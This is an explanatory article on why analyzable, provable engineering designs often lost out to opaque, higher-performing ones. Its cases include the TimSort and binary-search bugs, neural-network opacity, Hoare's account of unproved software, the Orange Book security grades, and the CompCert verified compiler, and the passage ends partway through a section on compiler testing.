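# When analyzable engineering designs lost out to opaque but higher-performing alternatives

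## What makes a design analyzable, and why would anyone give that up?

An engineering design is analyzable when engineers can predict the behaviour that matters by studying its structure, before anyone uses it. A structural engineer can calculate the load a truss will bear, and a programmer can sometimes prove that a piece of code never returns a wrong answer. A design is opaque when its structure is too complex to reason about, so people know its behaviour mainly from running it. Most large software is opaque in this sense, as are nearly all modern artificial intelligence (AI) systems.

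Engineers give up analyzability mostly because opaque designs perform better. A processor that guesses which instructions come next is faster on average than one that waits to find out, and a program that learns from a million photographs recognises cats far better than any rules a person has written down. The same choice has come up in operating systems, medicine, aviation and search engines. The outcomes there are relevant to AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from causing harm, because some of its researchers hope for alignment by construction, which means making an AI system's good behaviour follow from how its developers build it. The developers could then show in advance that the system will behave well, instead of only observing that it has so far.

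The word "analyzable" covers three properties that people often confuse. A design is provable if someone can show that it meets a precise statement of what it must do. It is predictable if someone can compute bounds on its behavior, such as the longest time it can take or the largest error it can make. It is readable if a person can understand why it acts as it does.

### Proving that a sorting routine works

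A sorting routine puts a list of numbers in ascending order. To prove anything about it, an engineer first needs a specification, a precise statement of what a system must and must not do. *Insertion Sort*, a chapter in Software Foundations, an online textbook on program proof, gives one with two requirements: the output is in order, and the output is a rearrangement of the input. Neither requirement is enough alone. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies the first, since an empty list has nothing out of order, and a program that returns its input unchanged satisfies the second.

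Insertion sort works roughly the way people arrange a hand of cards. The program sorts everything after the first number, then slides the first number into its place among the rest. The chapter tests the program on the list 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2, 6, 5, 3, 5 and gets the right answer, but this shows only that the program works for that list. There are about 2 × 10<sup>96</sup> different lists of ten 32-bit integers, and a machine checking a billion of them every second since the Big Bang would have checked fewer than 10<sup>27</sup>.

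A proof covers every input by examining the program instead of its outputs. Suppose the program inserts a number into a list that is already in order. If the new number is no larger than the first element, it goes in front and the list stays in order. If it is larger, it goes somewhere behind the first element, which still belongs in front because everything behind it is at least as large. Insertion therefore never breaks the order. An empty list is in order, and the program builds every longer list by insertions, so every output is in order, whatever its length. The rearrangement clause is easier to prove, because each insertion adds exactly one number and drops none.

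Formal verification is a proof of this sort, checked by computer, that a system meets its specification. People often write such proofs in a proof assistant, a program such as Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle or Lean that checks each step. In *Formal Methods in Industry*, a survey of where companies use these techniques, ter Beek, Chapman and colleagues explain that a test can reveal a run that goes wrong, but no finite set of tests can show that no such run exists. They still regard proof as a complement to testing.

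TimSort is the default sorting routine in Python, Java and Android. *Verifying OpenJDK's Sort Method for Generic Collections* (de Gouw, de Boer and colleagues, 2017) describes how a team tried to prove the Java version correct and failed because the code had a bug. TimSort keeps a list of the lengths of the stretches it has already sorted. Its programmers reserved space for that list on the assumption that each length exceeds the sum of the next two, but the code enforced this rule only near the end of the list. Given lengths of 120, 80, 25, 20 and 30, it merges 25 with 20 to make 45 and stops, even though 120 is now less than the sum of 80 and 45. If the rule is broken enough times, the list outgrows its space. The team built an array of 67,108,864 elements that needs 41 entries where the code had reserved 40, and the program crashed. By then, de Gouw and de Boer reported, billions of machines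 were using TimSort. The Java maintainers had responded to an earlier crash by reserving more room for medium-sized arrays, but the cause was not found until the proof failed.

### What a proof leaves to trust

A proof's guarantee holds only if everything in its trusted base is correct: the specification, the proof checker, the model of the hardware, and any unproved code.

Binary search is a standard example of a gap in the hardware model. The method finds an entry in an ordered list by looking at the middle, discarding the half that cannot contain the entry, and repeating. In *Programming Pearls*, Jon Bentley published a short version that he had proved correct by hand and then tested. Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, explained why it was still wrong. The program finds the middle by adding the two end positions and halving the sum. Machine integers have a maximum, about 2.1 billion for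 the usual kind, and on a list of roughly a billion entries or more the sum can exceed it and come out negative. The error went unnoticed for two decades. Bloch had written the same line into Java's standard library, where it remained for about nine years before it broke someone's program.

Bentley's reasoning holds for mathematical integers, which have no size limit. KeY, the tool the TimSort team used to prove properties of Java programs, can treat integers the same way, but de Gouw and colleagues consider that setting fit only for teaching. They chose settings that account for overflow, which made the proofs harder. KeY can also pass a proof step to an outside solver without checking the result, so anyone who trusts a proof that relies on this must also trust the solver.

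No tool can verify that the specification itself is right. A 2026 edition of *Insertion Sort* quotes the computer scientist Alan Perlis, "One can't proceed from the informal to the formal by formal means." The chapter defines "in order" in two ways and proves the definitions equivalent, which raises confidence in the specification but doesn't prove it right. A correct specification can also cover less than a reader assumes. De Gouw and colleagues proved that the repaired TimSort always finishes and never crashes. They had also planned to prove the two sorting clauses, but dropped that plan after they found that the original code violated its own rule about the lengths.

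### A program that recognises cats

A program that labels photographs "cat" or "no cat" receives each one as a grid of numbers giving the brightness of each colour at each point. Its specification would have to define which grids contain a cat, and nobody can write that definition. Testing is also harder, because a few lines of code can check a sorted list against the two clauses of its specification, but only a person's label can settle whether a picture contains a cat.

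The programs that do this well are neural networks. A neural network consists of layers of simple units, or neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by stored weights, adds up the results and passes the total on, usually after a small adjustment such as replacing negative totals with zero. A training procedure, not the developers, sets the weights. It starts from random values, compares the network's answers with labelled examples, and repeatedly adjusts every weight in the direction that reduces the error. The result is a learned model, a program whose behaviour comes from numerical parameters fitted to data rather than from written rules. A person can state the job of each line in the sorting routine, such as comparing two numbers, but can't tell what a weight is for by reading it, because training set its value only to reduce the error in combination with all the other weights.

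Researchers have tried reading the neurons instead. Distill, an online journal of machine learning, hosted a project to examine the roughly 10,000 neurons of InceptionV1, a well-known image classifier, one by one. The project had some success. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues argue in *Zoom In* that the connections between neurons contain meaningful algorithms. But many neurons don't fit a simple label. AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons* describes one that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

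In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017) raised the problem of specifying a self-driving car's recogniser, the part that has to tell people from other objects. They suggest specifying the whole car instead and leaving the recogniser without an exact specification of its own. "Keep a minimum distance from every object" is easy to state precisely and mentions no learned component. This is sensible, but it shifts much of the difficulty to modelling everything around the car, which a proof about the whole car requires. They concede that for rush-hour traffic it may be impossible even to list the variables such a model should contain.

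### One property without the others

Engineers can prove properties of a small neural network without knowing what its individual weights do. Aviation researchers have trained networks to stand in for ACAS Xu, a system that tells drones how to turn to avoid a collision. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani et al., 2026) reports that a tool named Reluplex proved ten properties of early networks of this kind. The computation grows exponentially with the size of the network, so the method is limited to small networks and to limited regions of their input.

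Engineers can predict how long a neural network will take to run even when they can't read how it reaches its answer. The worst-case execution time of a piece of code is an upper bound on how long it can take to run. *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures* (Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues, 2026) computes this bound for a classifier modelled on GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1). The network does essentially the same arithmetic whatever the picture shows, so the engineers could bound each layer separately and add up the bounds, for a total of 29 billion processor cycles. (The timing tool could not model the processor on their test board, so the figure is for a different chip.) *Designing Neural Networks for Real-Time Systems* (2020) gives a guarantee of 82.83 milliseconds for a network in a case study with a 100-millisecond deadline. That guarantee depends on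 a simplified number format, and the paper could not guarantee meeting the deadline with ordinary floating-point numbers. Both results cover only how long the network takes to answer, not whether the answer is right.

Bentley's binary search was readable but wrong. Readable code can also have an unpredictable running time. Schoeberl, Jellum and colleagues (2025), in *Worst-case performance for real-time systems*, observe that modern processors are too complex for anyone to know a program's true worst-case running time, and that two nearly identical programs can get very different bounds depending on where in memory they keep their data. Even the insertion sort proof does not cover speed. Software Foundations states how much time and memory an insertion takes, but says it will not prove this.

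### What analyzability costs

Analyzability has two disadvantages. The first is the performance gap, which is how much worse the analyzable design does than its opaque rival on whatever buyers measure. Schoeberl and colleagues explain what causes this gap in processors. Most processors have a cache, a small fast memory for recently used data, which saves a great deal of time on average. An engineer computing a worst case often cannot tell whether a given item will be in the cache and has to assume that it will not. A processor built for average speed can therefore have a high provable bound on its worst-case running time, and one built for a low bound will generally be slower on average. A system with hard deadlines needs the low bound anyway. Ease of analysis has no value of its own in this comparison. Schoeberl and colleagues also describe a very simple processor whose bound is close to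 its true worst case, and they would probably reject it because both figures are high.

The other drawback is assurance cost, the extra money and time needed to establish that a design meets its specification. Beckert, Sanders and colleagues spent about four person-months proving 900 lines of Java correct (*Formally Verifying an Efficient Sorter*). The main routine's specification took eight lines, but guiding the prover took about 2,500 more. The proof also exposed a case in which the original program would run forever. The finished sorter is 1.3 to 1.8 times as fast on large inputs as the one in Java's standard library, so the only drawback in this case was the assurance cost.

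The effort that assurance takes is also hard to forecast. TimSort contains two routines that are near mirror images of each other, and de Gouw and colleagues had different teams verify them. One team needed about two and a half days and the other about thirty days. Most of the other routines took three person-months the first time and about a week when the team later proved them again with better tools. By then the specifications already existed, and finding the right ones had taken much of the original effort.

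A contest between an analyzable design and an opaque one can end in four ways. The analyzable design may drop out of ordinary use, keep a niche, as time-predictable processors do in systems with hard deadlines, or win outright, or engineers may combine the two. The TimSort repair ended differently in different projects. The team offered a version that restored the broken rule, with a proof that it could not crash and no loss of speed. Python and several other projects repaired the rule. The main Java project instead changed a few numbers to reserve more space, and so kept an algorithm for which the team could not state a correct rule. Speed is unlikely to have decided Java's choice, since the proven version was no slower. What usually decides these contests is as much an economic question as a technical one.

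Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center combined a neural network with a table that corrects its mistakes. They worked with simplified open-source versions of the collision-avoidance system ACAS X, which relies on a table listing the best advice for each point on a grid of situations. Even a heavily thinned version of the ACAS Xu table exceeds two gigabytes, while a current flight computer has about half a gigabyte of memory. A neural network can compress the table but gets some entries wrong, up to 3 percent in the better configurations. The researchers therefore run the network on every entry and store the right answers for the ones it gets wrong in a small second table. The combined system agrees with the original table at every grid point and, for horizontal manoeuvres, takes up almost a thousand times less space. The guarantee does not extend to situations between grid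 points. It also depends on having a table with the right answer for every case on the grid, which nobody can supply for a task such as recognising cats in photographs.

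## Why did most software come to be built without proof?

In the 1970s many computer scientists expected that programmers would have to prove large programs correct, because otherwise nobody could rely on them. Professionally written programs reached customers with one to ten errors per thousand lines, and a single wrong line can in principle bring down a whole system. At that rate, a million-line program would contain at least a thousand errors, any of which might be disastrous. Tony Hoare, who had published a set of logical rules for proving programs correct in 1969, shared this worry. He recalls in *Retrospective* (2009) that he expected testing to work less and less well as programs grew.

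The programs grew anyway, and most of them worked. In *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?*, Hoare (1996) cited telephone exchanges that ran on tens of millions of lines of code and took thousands of updates a year, although hardly anyone had proved anything about software of that size.

### Proofs that nobody reads

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, the best-known attack on program proof, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued that computer scientists had misunderstood why people trust mathematics. Published proofs are often wrong. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map stood for eleven years before another mathematician found the flaw. An American and a Japanese team of topologists reached contradictory results, exchanged proofs, and could not find an error in either. Mathematicians come to believe a theorem because colleagues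 read the proof, explain it to each other, find other proofs, generalise the result and use it in their own work.

Nobody does this for a proof that a billing program is correct. Such a proof runs to dozens of pages even for a small program and contains no ideas a reader could use elsewhere. De Millo and colleagues concluded that people could accept these proofs only on faith.

Some of De Millo and colleagues' objections would apply even if people did read the proofs. Real specifications are enormous and keep changing. The French national railway's payroll, for example, had more than 3,000 pay rates, with different ones for going uphill and downhill. De Millo and colleagues saw no reason why a proof about one version of a program should carry over to a version that differed by a single line. They also thought that confidence in a proof could do harm, and they compared Euclid, a programming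 language meant for verified programs, to the Titanic. Euclid's designers had made no special provision for handling errors while a program runs, on the grounds that verified programs should not have any.

DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis's 1977 conference version of the paper includes a story about a text editor at Berkeley. Jim Morris had written a fast method for finding a word in a text and had proved it correct. In this case the proved design performed better, but another programmer, who did not understand it, replaced it with a much slower method that he or she found easier to read.

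Six months after the 1979 article, the same journal printed replies from readers in *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (1979). W. D. Maurer answered that nobody reads the output of a compiler either. A compiler translates a programmer's code into machine instructions, which programmers once did by hand. They resisted giving this up but learned to trust the compiler, and Maurer hoped they would learn to trust a proof-checking program in the same way. He also disputed the point about changes, arguing that if a programmer alters one subroutine, the proofs of the others usually still stand, so only part of the work has to be redone. Leslie Lamport compared an unproved program to a conjecture, and objected to the idea that a general election could decide whether a theorem is correct.

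Maurer was right that people don't have to read every step of a proof. A machine checked the steps of the TimSort proof. The specification still has to be right, though, and Maurer conceded that it usually contains more mistakes than the program. He also said that proof had gone from impossible to "merely hideously expensive". He offered to prove a two-page cheque-writing program correct for about $10,000, and agreed that this was not worth the money.

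Richard Hill, of the market research firm A.C. Nielsen, wrote in another letter that he would rather have a program with two bugs now than a perfect one next year. A business with that preference might decline a proof even at a much lower price. Hill cited a survey of 69 data-processing departments in which emergency fixes and routine debugging, which a proof would have reduced, took up 17 percent of maintenance time, while improvements that users had asked for took 40 percent.

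De Millo and colleagues replied that there was no objective evidence that proof found errors as effectively as even casual testing. This was a fair challenge in 1979, when nobody had yet verified a working commercial system. In a later note on his *Letter to the Editor* (1979), Lamport complained that they had compared sensible engineering without verification to a kind of verification that only its most naive supporters wanted, though he admitted there had been quite a few of them. De Millo and colleagues' paper still annoys people. In *A Polemical Overreach* (2019), Lipton reports that someone advised the editor of an anthology of classic computer science papers to leave it out.

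The article probably did not turn industry away from proof, since industry barely used proof to begin with. It does not seem to have changed researchers' minds either. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2021), De Millo looked through a large set of papers on program verification and found that very few mentioned the article.

### How unproved software became reliable

Hoare had spent most of his career on program proof when he wrote a 1996 paper explaining why the world had managed without it. He cited a study by the sociologist Donald MacKenzie of several thousand deaths linked to dependence on computers. Software errors explained only about ten of them, and most of those came from miscalculated radiation doses in cancer treatment. Hoare gave most of the credit for this record to four practices that other branches of engineering also use.

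One is management. In a well-run project, experienced colleagues review the requirements, design, code and test plans, and the designer has to convince them before the work moves on. This is close to the social checking that De Millo and colleagues admired in mathematics, but the reviewers read designs and code, not formal proofs.

Testing worked better than Hoare had expected because a good manufacturer uses a failed test to correct the production method as well as the faulty product. In software the production method is largely the programmers, and Hoare said in 2009 that tests "test the programmer, not the program". Programmers who keep failing tests move to other work, and those who survive ten years of testing and deadlines write reliable code.

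Debugging means correcting errors one at a time as they turn up, which Hoare compared to fighting mosquitoes by swatting the ones that bite. He thought this seemingly hopeless method works for large programs because bugs come in two kinds. Some cause failures almost at once, and programmers remove them. Far more hardly ever cause failures, because customers use even a very general program in a few habitual ways. Suppose users of a mature system report a hundred new errors a year, each so rare that it would recur only once in five thousand years. The system then contains about half a million such errors. Correcting every reported error would take a thousand years to remove a fifth of them, so after a certain point it is better to leave them alone. Hoare called this division of bugs a conjecture and asked researchers to check it against real error records.

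The last practice is over-engineering. Civil engineers build a beam several times stronger than their calculations require, and programmers can do something similar when memory and processing power are cheap. They write code to handle cases that should never arise, reject messages that look implausible, and arrange for the system to restart quickly from a recent valid state. Hoare described programs that regularly scan a system's tables and reset suspicious entries to safe values, which lengthened the average time between crashes from hours to months. These programs sometimes lose data, which nobody notices in a telephone exchange but would be dangerous in air traffic control.

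Research on proof contributed to ordinary software indirectly, through type checking. Most modern languages make the programmer declare what type of value each variable can hold, such as a whole number or a piece of text. Before the program runs, the compiler checks that each variable can hold nothing else, which amounts to a small automatic proof of a weak property. This takes the programmer little effort, and Hoare said that no programmer on a large, changing system would want to give it up. So software engineers kept some analyzability where it was easy to get.

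Hoare's explanation of debugging assumes that users stay on familiar paths, but attackers look for rare errors. By 2009 Hoare had concluded that attackers had done more for program proof than any accident. He and others had long expected that a fatal software failure, followed by an expensive lawsuit, would persuade managers to adopt it. When a software error destroyed the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996, the managers ordered more testing instead. This was reasonable, since a test that ran the faulty code would have exposed the error. The worst attacks, which Hoare estimated cost about $4 billion each, exploited flaws that no reasonable set of tests would have found. Companies began to buy tools that analyse the text of a program, and some of those tools rely on mathematical proof.

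### Why the simpler system spreads first

Good engineering practice explains how unproved software became good enough, but not why carefully designed rivals failed to win on quality. The programmer Richard Gabriel offered an explanation around 1990 in an essay whose argument became known as "worse is better". Gabriel worked on Lisp, an elegantly designed programming language with a devoted following, and had watched it lose ground to the language C and the operating system Unix.

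Gabriel contrasted two styles of design. In the style he associated with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), the designer must get the behaviour right, even if that makes the code complicated. In the style he associated with Bell Labs, where Unix and C originated, the code must be simple, and the designer may give up some correctness to keep it so. His example is a program that is interrupted while waiting for the operating system to do something, such as read a file. An MIT-style system would put everything back in order and resume the request without the program having to do anything. Unix sometimes returned an error code, and the programmer had to remember to check for it and try again.

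The simpler system is finished sooner, needs less hardware and is easier to move to new machines, so it reaches many users while the better one is still being built. Those users get used to its faults, and their number makes it worthwhile to improve the system until it is nearly as good as the one its designers chose not to build. By then, the developers of the better system have to persuade those users to switch.

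This fits Hoare's account of debugging, because when a system has many users, the bugs that affect them are found quickly. But Gabriel was generalising from a few systems he knew well, and he later published arguments against his own thesis. The improvement he described can also make a program more dependable without making it easier to analyse, and years of patches often make analysis harder.

### The government tries to create a market

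The United States government made the most determined attempt to reverse this outcome. Lipner's *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* traces that attempt to a problem at the end of the 1960s. The armed forces wanted to store secret and unclassified information on the same computer and let people without clearance use that computer. In 1970, experts reported that existing technology could not do this safely.

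In 1972 a second panel proposed to solve this by making all access to information pass through one mechanism, which had to be able to protect itself and be "small and simple enough to be subject to complete analysis ...". Engineers called an implementation of this idea a security kernel. Only the kernel has to be analyzable, and the rest of the operating system can be opaque as long as the kernel controls its access to the data.

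At first the government paid contractors to build such systems. In the late 1970s it decided to grade commercial products instead, hoping that manufacturers would compete for the grades. The grading rules, published in 1983 as the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, became known as the Orange Book. They distinguish discretionary controls, which let a file's owner decide who may see it, from mandatory controls, which no user can override. Under mandatory controls, the system assigns a classification to every file and a clearance to every user.

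The table gives the classes from lowest to highest, with the number of evaluations that Lipner lists for each.

| Class | Name | Main addition | Evaluations, 1984–1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | Minimal protection | None | – |
| C1 | Discretionary security protection | Owners control access to their files | 1 |
| C2 | Controlled access protection | Records of what each user did; no data left over from deleted files | 32 |
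| B1 | Labeled security protection | Mandatory controls | 28 |
| B2 | Structured protection | A mathematical statement of the security policy | 6 |
| B3 | Security domains | A security core small enough to analyse thoroughly | 5 |
| A1 | Verified design | A proof that the design obeys the policy | 4 |

To reach A1, a manufacturer had to write the security policy as a mathematical model, write a formal specification of the system's design, and prove that the design satisfied the policy. It also had to use formal methods to look for covert channels, which are indirect ways of leaking information. One program might, for example, signal to another by keeping a disk busy or idle. A1 did not require a proof about the code itself. The manufacturer only had to argue informally that the code matched the specification. Drafts of the Orange Book had included a higher class, A2, with verification down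 to the source code, but the final version treated this as a matter for the future. (Researchers did prove the code of a small operating-system kernel, seL4, in 2009.)

The officials who wrote the rules expected manufacturers to move up through the classes. A company would have its existing product graded at C2, then add mandatory controls to reach B1, which insiders called "training wheels". From there it would go on to the higher classes that the government really wanted.

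Most companies never got past the lower classes. Only four of the 76 evaluations were at A1, against 32 at C2. Even these figures overstate the programme's success, since several products were evaluated more than once in successive versions. By 1990 only two general-purpose operating systems had reached B2 or higher. The government had by then lowered its aims. In a 1987 policy with the slogan "C2 by '92", it told agencies that handled national security information to use class C2 systems, and most manufacturers were having their standard products graded at that level anyway.

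### Digital's security kernel

Digital Equipment Corporation, one of the largest computer makers of the time, came close to selling an A1 system. *A VMM Security Kernel for the VAX Architecture*, by Karger, Zurko and colleagues, described the project in 1990, when it was well advanced. The VAX was Digital's main line of computers, and most VAX customers ran the VMS operating system.

The engineers built a virtual-machine monitor, a program that makes one computer behave like several separate ones, each running its own operating system. They had rejected the more obvious approach of building a secure kernel and adding software on top that imitated VMS. Writing the imitation would have cost about as much as writing VMS, and they would have had to copy every later change to VMS, which they thought too expensive for "the limited market" in A1 systems. With the monitor, an analyst could run ordinary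 VMS in a virtual machine cleared for secret data while a colleague ran it in an unclassified one. The monitor only had to keep the virtual machines apart, so bugs in VMS did not matter for security.

The VAX hardware was not designed to run virtual machines. Some instructions revealed whether a program was running with full privileges, so an operating system could have detected that it did not control the real machine. The engineers changed the processor's microcode, the lowest layer of its programming, so that these instructions either handed control to the kernel or gave the answer a real machine would have given. VMS first started up inside a virtual machine in July 1984.

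By 1990 about forty engineers and managers were using the kernel they were building for their daily work. The kernel delivered between 30 and 90 percent of the capacity of ordinary VMS, depending on the task. The formal specification was unfinished, but the engineers estimated it would be about 12,400 lines long. Writing it had already exposed several bugs in the kernel. Karger and colleagues thought having one person write the code and another specify it was valuable even if nobody ever completed a proof. They also warned that a successful proof would not rule out mistakes in the code.

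Digital cancelled the project that same year because it judged the market too small. IBM had built a B2 system in the mid-1980s, but it stopped selling the system and gave it to a security consultancy.

### What high assurance cost

The best figures on assurance cost from this period come from LOCK, a government-funded project that aimed at A1 or better. Its contractors had to keep detailed records of their hours. The formal work required for A1 added about 58 percent to the cost of developing the security-critical software, and it uncovered about two thirds of the security flaws found in the critical mechanisms.

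This looks like a good bargain for a buyer who cares mainly about those mechanisms. But LOCK later became a product for filtering military mail, and only about one in seven of the flaws the developers found in the mail system were of a type that formal methods could have caught. The rest concerned things the formal model did not describe.

### Why so few customers wanted it

Lipner mostly blames weak demand. He helped conceive the VAX kernel and reviewed the Orange Book before publication, so he is not a neutral source, but the record supports him. Commercial customers did not want mandatory controls, and the government was too small a customer to change how manufacturers built their products. The government's C2 policy also let agencies meet their obligations with systems much cheaper than those rated A1.

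Manufacturers also complained about the evaluations. IBM's access-control product RACF, which an official had named as an example of class C2, was rated C1 in 1984. It apparently did not clear old data from newly created files, and IBM's engineers thought that doing so would slow it down too much. Evaluators and manufacturers also disagreed about wording, such as whether the Orange Book's requirement for access controls on "named objects" covered the channels through which programs send each other messages. An online forum for such questions collected more than 2,500 entries. Manufacturers also had to write design documents solely for the evaluators, which did not help the people writing the code. These problems made a grade harder to earn, but they don't explain why A1 did so much worse than C2. The disputes Lipner describes are mostly about C2 and B1, and sixty evaluations at those two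 classes succeeded.

Missing features probably mattered more. Digital's kernel ran on only five models of VAX, could keep only a limited number of virtual machines active at once, and was slower than the product it was meant to protect. SCOMP, a Honeywell system that did reach A1, could not run software written for existing operating systems. A buyer who chose either gave up performance or convenience every day for protection against an attack that might never happen.

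The deepest problem may have been the security policy itself, because engineers had chosen a property they could prove rather than the one users needed. The standard mathematical model of mandatory security, which David Bell and Leonard LaPadula developed in the early 1970s, forbids a program to read information above its clearance. It also forbids a program that handles secret information to write anything a less cleared user could read, since the program might be leaking secrets. These rules are easy to state and to prove things about, but they make ordinary office work difficult. Someone working at the secret level cannot simply send an unclassified reply to an unclassified message. The Naval Research Laboratory tried the model on military email and found the result almost unusable. Designers got around this by exempting certain trusted programs from the rules, but then the proof no longer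 covered what those programs did.

Grading did not make products noticeably harder to break into either. In the late 1990s independent researchers began to publish security flaws in commercial software, and Lipner writes that evaluated products fared no better under attack than others. He does not single out A1 systems, and so few existed that he could hardly have had much evidence about them. Most evaluated products were at C2 or B1, where the rules required certain security features and documents but no proof that the design was sound. The finding is therefore evidence against grading products by their features and paperwork, but it does not show how well a verified design would have stood up. In 2014 the American scheme that succeeded the Orange Book decided that broad evaluations of operating systems were not worth their cost, and kept only narrow tests of particular features.

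### What still holds companies back

Chip makers and developers of cryptographic code, among others, now use proof regularly. Elsewhere, workplace obstacles have replaced market ones. In a survey published by Mario Gleirscher and Diego Marmsoler in 2020, 216 practitioners and researchers wanted to use formal methods more than they had in the past, but found them hard to use. They named scalability, skills and education among the main difficulties. In the same year, Hubert Garavel, Maurice ter Beek and Jaco van de Pol surveyed 130 experts in formal methods, who most often blamed engineers' lack of training.

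People who answer such surveys tend to be interested in formal methods already. A manager who has never considered a proof would probably give a reason closer to the one Richard Hill gave in 1979. Hoare accepted a version of it in 2009, writing that there will always be a point at which a precise specification costs more than it is worth and testing is cheaper.

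## How did a proved-correct compiler find users without being the fastest?

Besides translating a program into machine instructions, most compilers optimise it, rewriting it to do the same job faster or in less memory. Sometimes a compiler produces, without warning, instructions that do something different from what the programmer wrote, which engineers call a miscompilation. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a C function that sets x to 1 and y to 255 and returns whether x is greater than y. One version of GCC, a free and widely used compiler, turned it into code that returned true.

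A compiler mistake can mean that a proof about C code doesn't hold for the compiled program, which is what the processor runs. Engineers who rely on such a proof must therefore also trust the compiler.

For many programs, a precise specification takes more effort than it is worth, as Hoare accepted, but a compiler's is short. *Verifying a compiler* (Leroy, 2011) describes compilers as "complicated programs with a simple specification". The specification requires that if the compiler accepts a program, the machine code behaves as the source prescribes. John McCarthy and James Painter published a proof for a compiler of arithmetic expressions in 1967. Proving a compiler that engineers could use at work took another four decades. Xavier Leroy's team at Inria, the French national institute for computing research, released the first public version of CompCert in 2008. It compiles almost all of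 the C language, and its proof runs to 100,000 lines in the proof assistant Rocq and took six person-years, according to Leroy, Blazy and colleagues (2016), in *CompCert*.

### What the theorem guarantees

CompCert's theorem is about a program's observable behaviour. This means whether the program finishes, fails or runs forever, and the sequence of its exchanges with the outside world, such as requests to the operating system and signals to hardware. Arithmetic and ordinary memory use do not count, so the compiler can rearrange them.

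Let S be a source program, C the code that CompCert produces from it, and Beh(P) the set of behaviours that a program P can have. If CompCert compiles S into C without reporting an error, and S has no undefined behaviour, then

Beh(C) ⊆ Beh(S).

The compiled program can do only what the source program allows. It need not be able to do everything the source allows, because C leaves some choices to the compiler. Leroy and colleagues give the example of a program that adds the results of two functions, the first of which prints "f" and the second "g". C allows either function to run first, so the source program can print "fg" or "gf". CompCert always runs the second function first, so the compiled program can only print "gf".

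Undefined behaviour means that the C standard places no limits on what a program may do after certain errors, such as writing to the third element of a two-element array. The write might land in unused memory, or it might overwrite the address from which the processor should continue. CompCert might also delete the write because nothing uses the value. The full theorem covers programs with such errors too, but it only requires the compiled code to follow the source up to the error.

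CompCert's correctness theorem does not cover speed. It also does not require CompCert to compile anything, since a compiler that rejected every program would satisfy it.

### Proving one optimisation

CompCert compiles a program in 20 passes, each making a limited change. Leroy's team proved 15 of them correct separately in Rocq and then combined the proofs, since a sequence of passes preserves the program's behaviour if every pass does.

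The proof of each pass is a simulation argument. A program's state consists of its position in the code, the contents of memory, and the values in its registers, the processor's own storage slots. The person writing the proof defines when a state s of the original program matches a state t of the rewritten one, written s ~ t. In the simplest kind of simulation, they must show that whenever s ~ t and the original can step from s to s′, the rewritten program can step from t to some t′ with the same input and output, and s′ ~ t′. If the two programs start in matching states, they stay matched for as long as they run. Machine code can do only one thing next in a given state with a given input, so the rewritten program has no other behaviours to check.

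Common subexpression elimination, for example, is an optimisation that avoids calculating the same thing twice. As the compiler goes through the program, it records equations that must hold after each instruction.

| Step | Original program | Optimised program | Equations recorded after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x := a + b | x := a + b | x = a + b |
| 2 | y := x × 2 | y := x × 2 | x = a + b; y = x × 2 |
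| 3 | r := a + b | r := x | x = a + b; y = x × 2; r = x |

At step 3 the compiler finds that x already holds a + b and replaces the addition with a copy. For this pass, *Simple, light, yet formally verified, global common subexpression elimination* (Monniaux and Six, 2021) defines two states as matching if they have the same registers and memory and the recorded equations are true. The states match before step 3, so x = a + b in both programs. The original program then puts a + b into r, and the optimised program puts x into r. These values are equal, so the states still match after the step.

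The proof must also show that the recorded equations stay true. Suppose the program changed a between steps 1 and 3. The equation x = a + b might then be false, and copying x into r would miscompile the program. When the program assigns a new value to a register, CompCert avoids this error by discarding every equation that mentions that register. If a programmer had forgotten that rule, the proof would have failed at this point.

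### Checking the output of unproved code

Proofs like this get long. CompCert's inlining pass, which replaces a call to a function with a copy of the function, takes about 560 lines of code and 2,100 lines of proof. Monniaux and Six also point out that a new version of Rocq, a new processor or a change elsewhere in CompCert can break an existing proof. Programmers writing in Rocq must show that every recursive function finishes, and they cannot use the processor's built-in integers, which makes efficient algorithms hard to write.

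CompCert's developers leave some of the cleverest code unproved and test its output with a verified checker, a small proved program that accepts or rejects each result. In Monniaux and Six's optimisation, an unproved program can use any fast method to search for equations. The checker confirms that no equations are assumed at the start of the function and that each instruction preserves the equations listed after it. A mistake in the search can stop compilation or make the compiled program slower, but it can't make the program wrong. CompCert has used the same approach since 2013 for register allocation, which decides which values to keep in registers.

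*Optimizations and security in the CompCert verified compiler*, a 2023 talk by Bonneau, Boulmé and colleagues, applies this method to the order of instructions. While a processor waits for a slow multiplication, it can run the next instruction if that instruction does not need the result. Suppose the original code computes a × b, then a − b, then adds c to the product. An unproved scheduler moves the subtraction to the front and puts the product in a different register. The checker works out what each register holds in terms of the starting values. In both versions, one register ends up with (a × b) + c and another with a − b, and nothing later uses the register that held the product, so the checker accepts the new order. Choosing a good order requires detailed timing data that processor makers rarely publish, but the check is sound even if that data is wrong.

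The Hasp Project's lecture slides, *Formal Verification of Compilers*, note that this method is most clearly worthwhile when checking an answer is easier than finding it. Engineers also have to hope that the checker seldom rejects an answer, because a rejection can leave them without a compiled program.

### Testing compilers with random programs

Around the time Airbus began to evaluate CompCert, researchers at the University of Utah were testing C compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared the outputs. If one compiler's output differed from the majority, that compiler probably had a bug.

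This only works if each test program has exactly one correct answer. The 1999 C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and 52 kinds of choice left to the compiler, and Csmith had to generate programs whose results didn't depend on any of them. Each program ended by printing a number computed from the final values of its variables. A majority vote would miss an error that most compilers shared, but Yang and colleagues never saw even two unrelated compilers give the same wrong answer.

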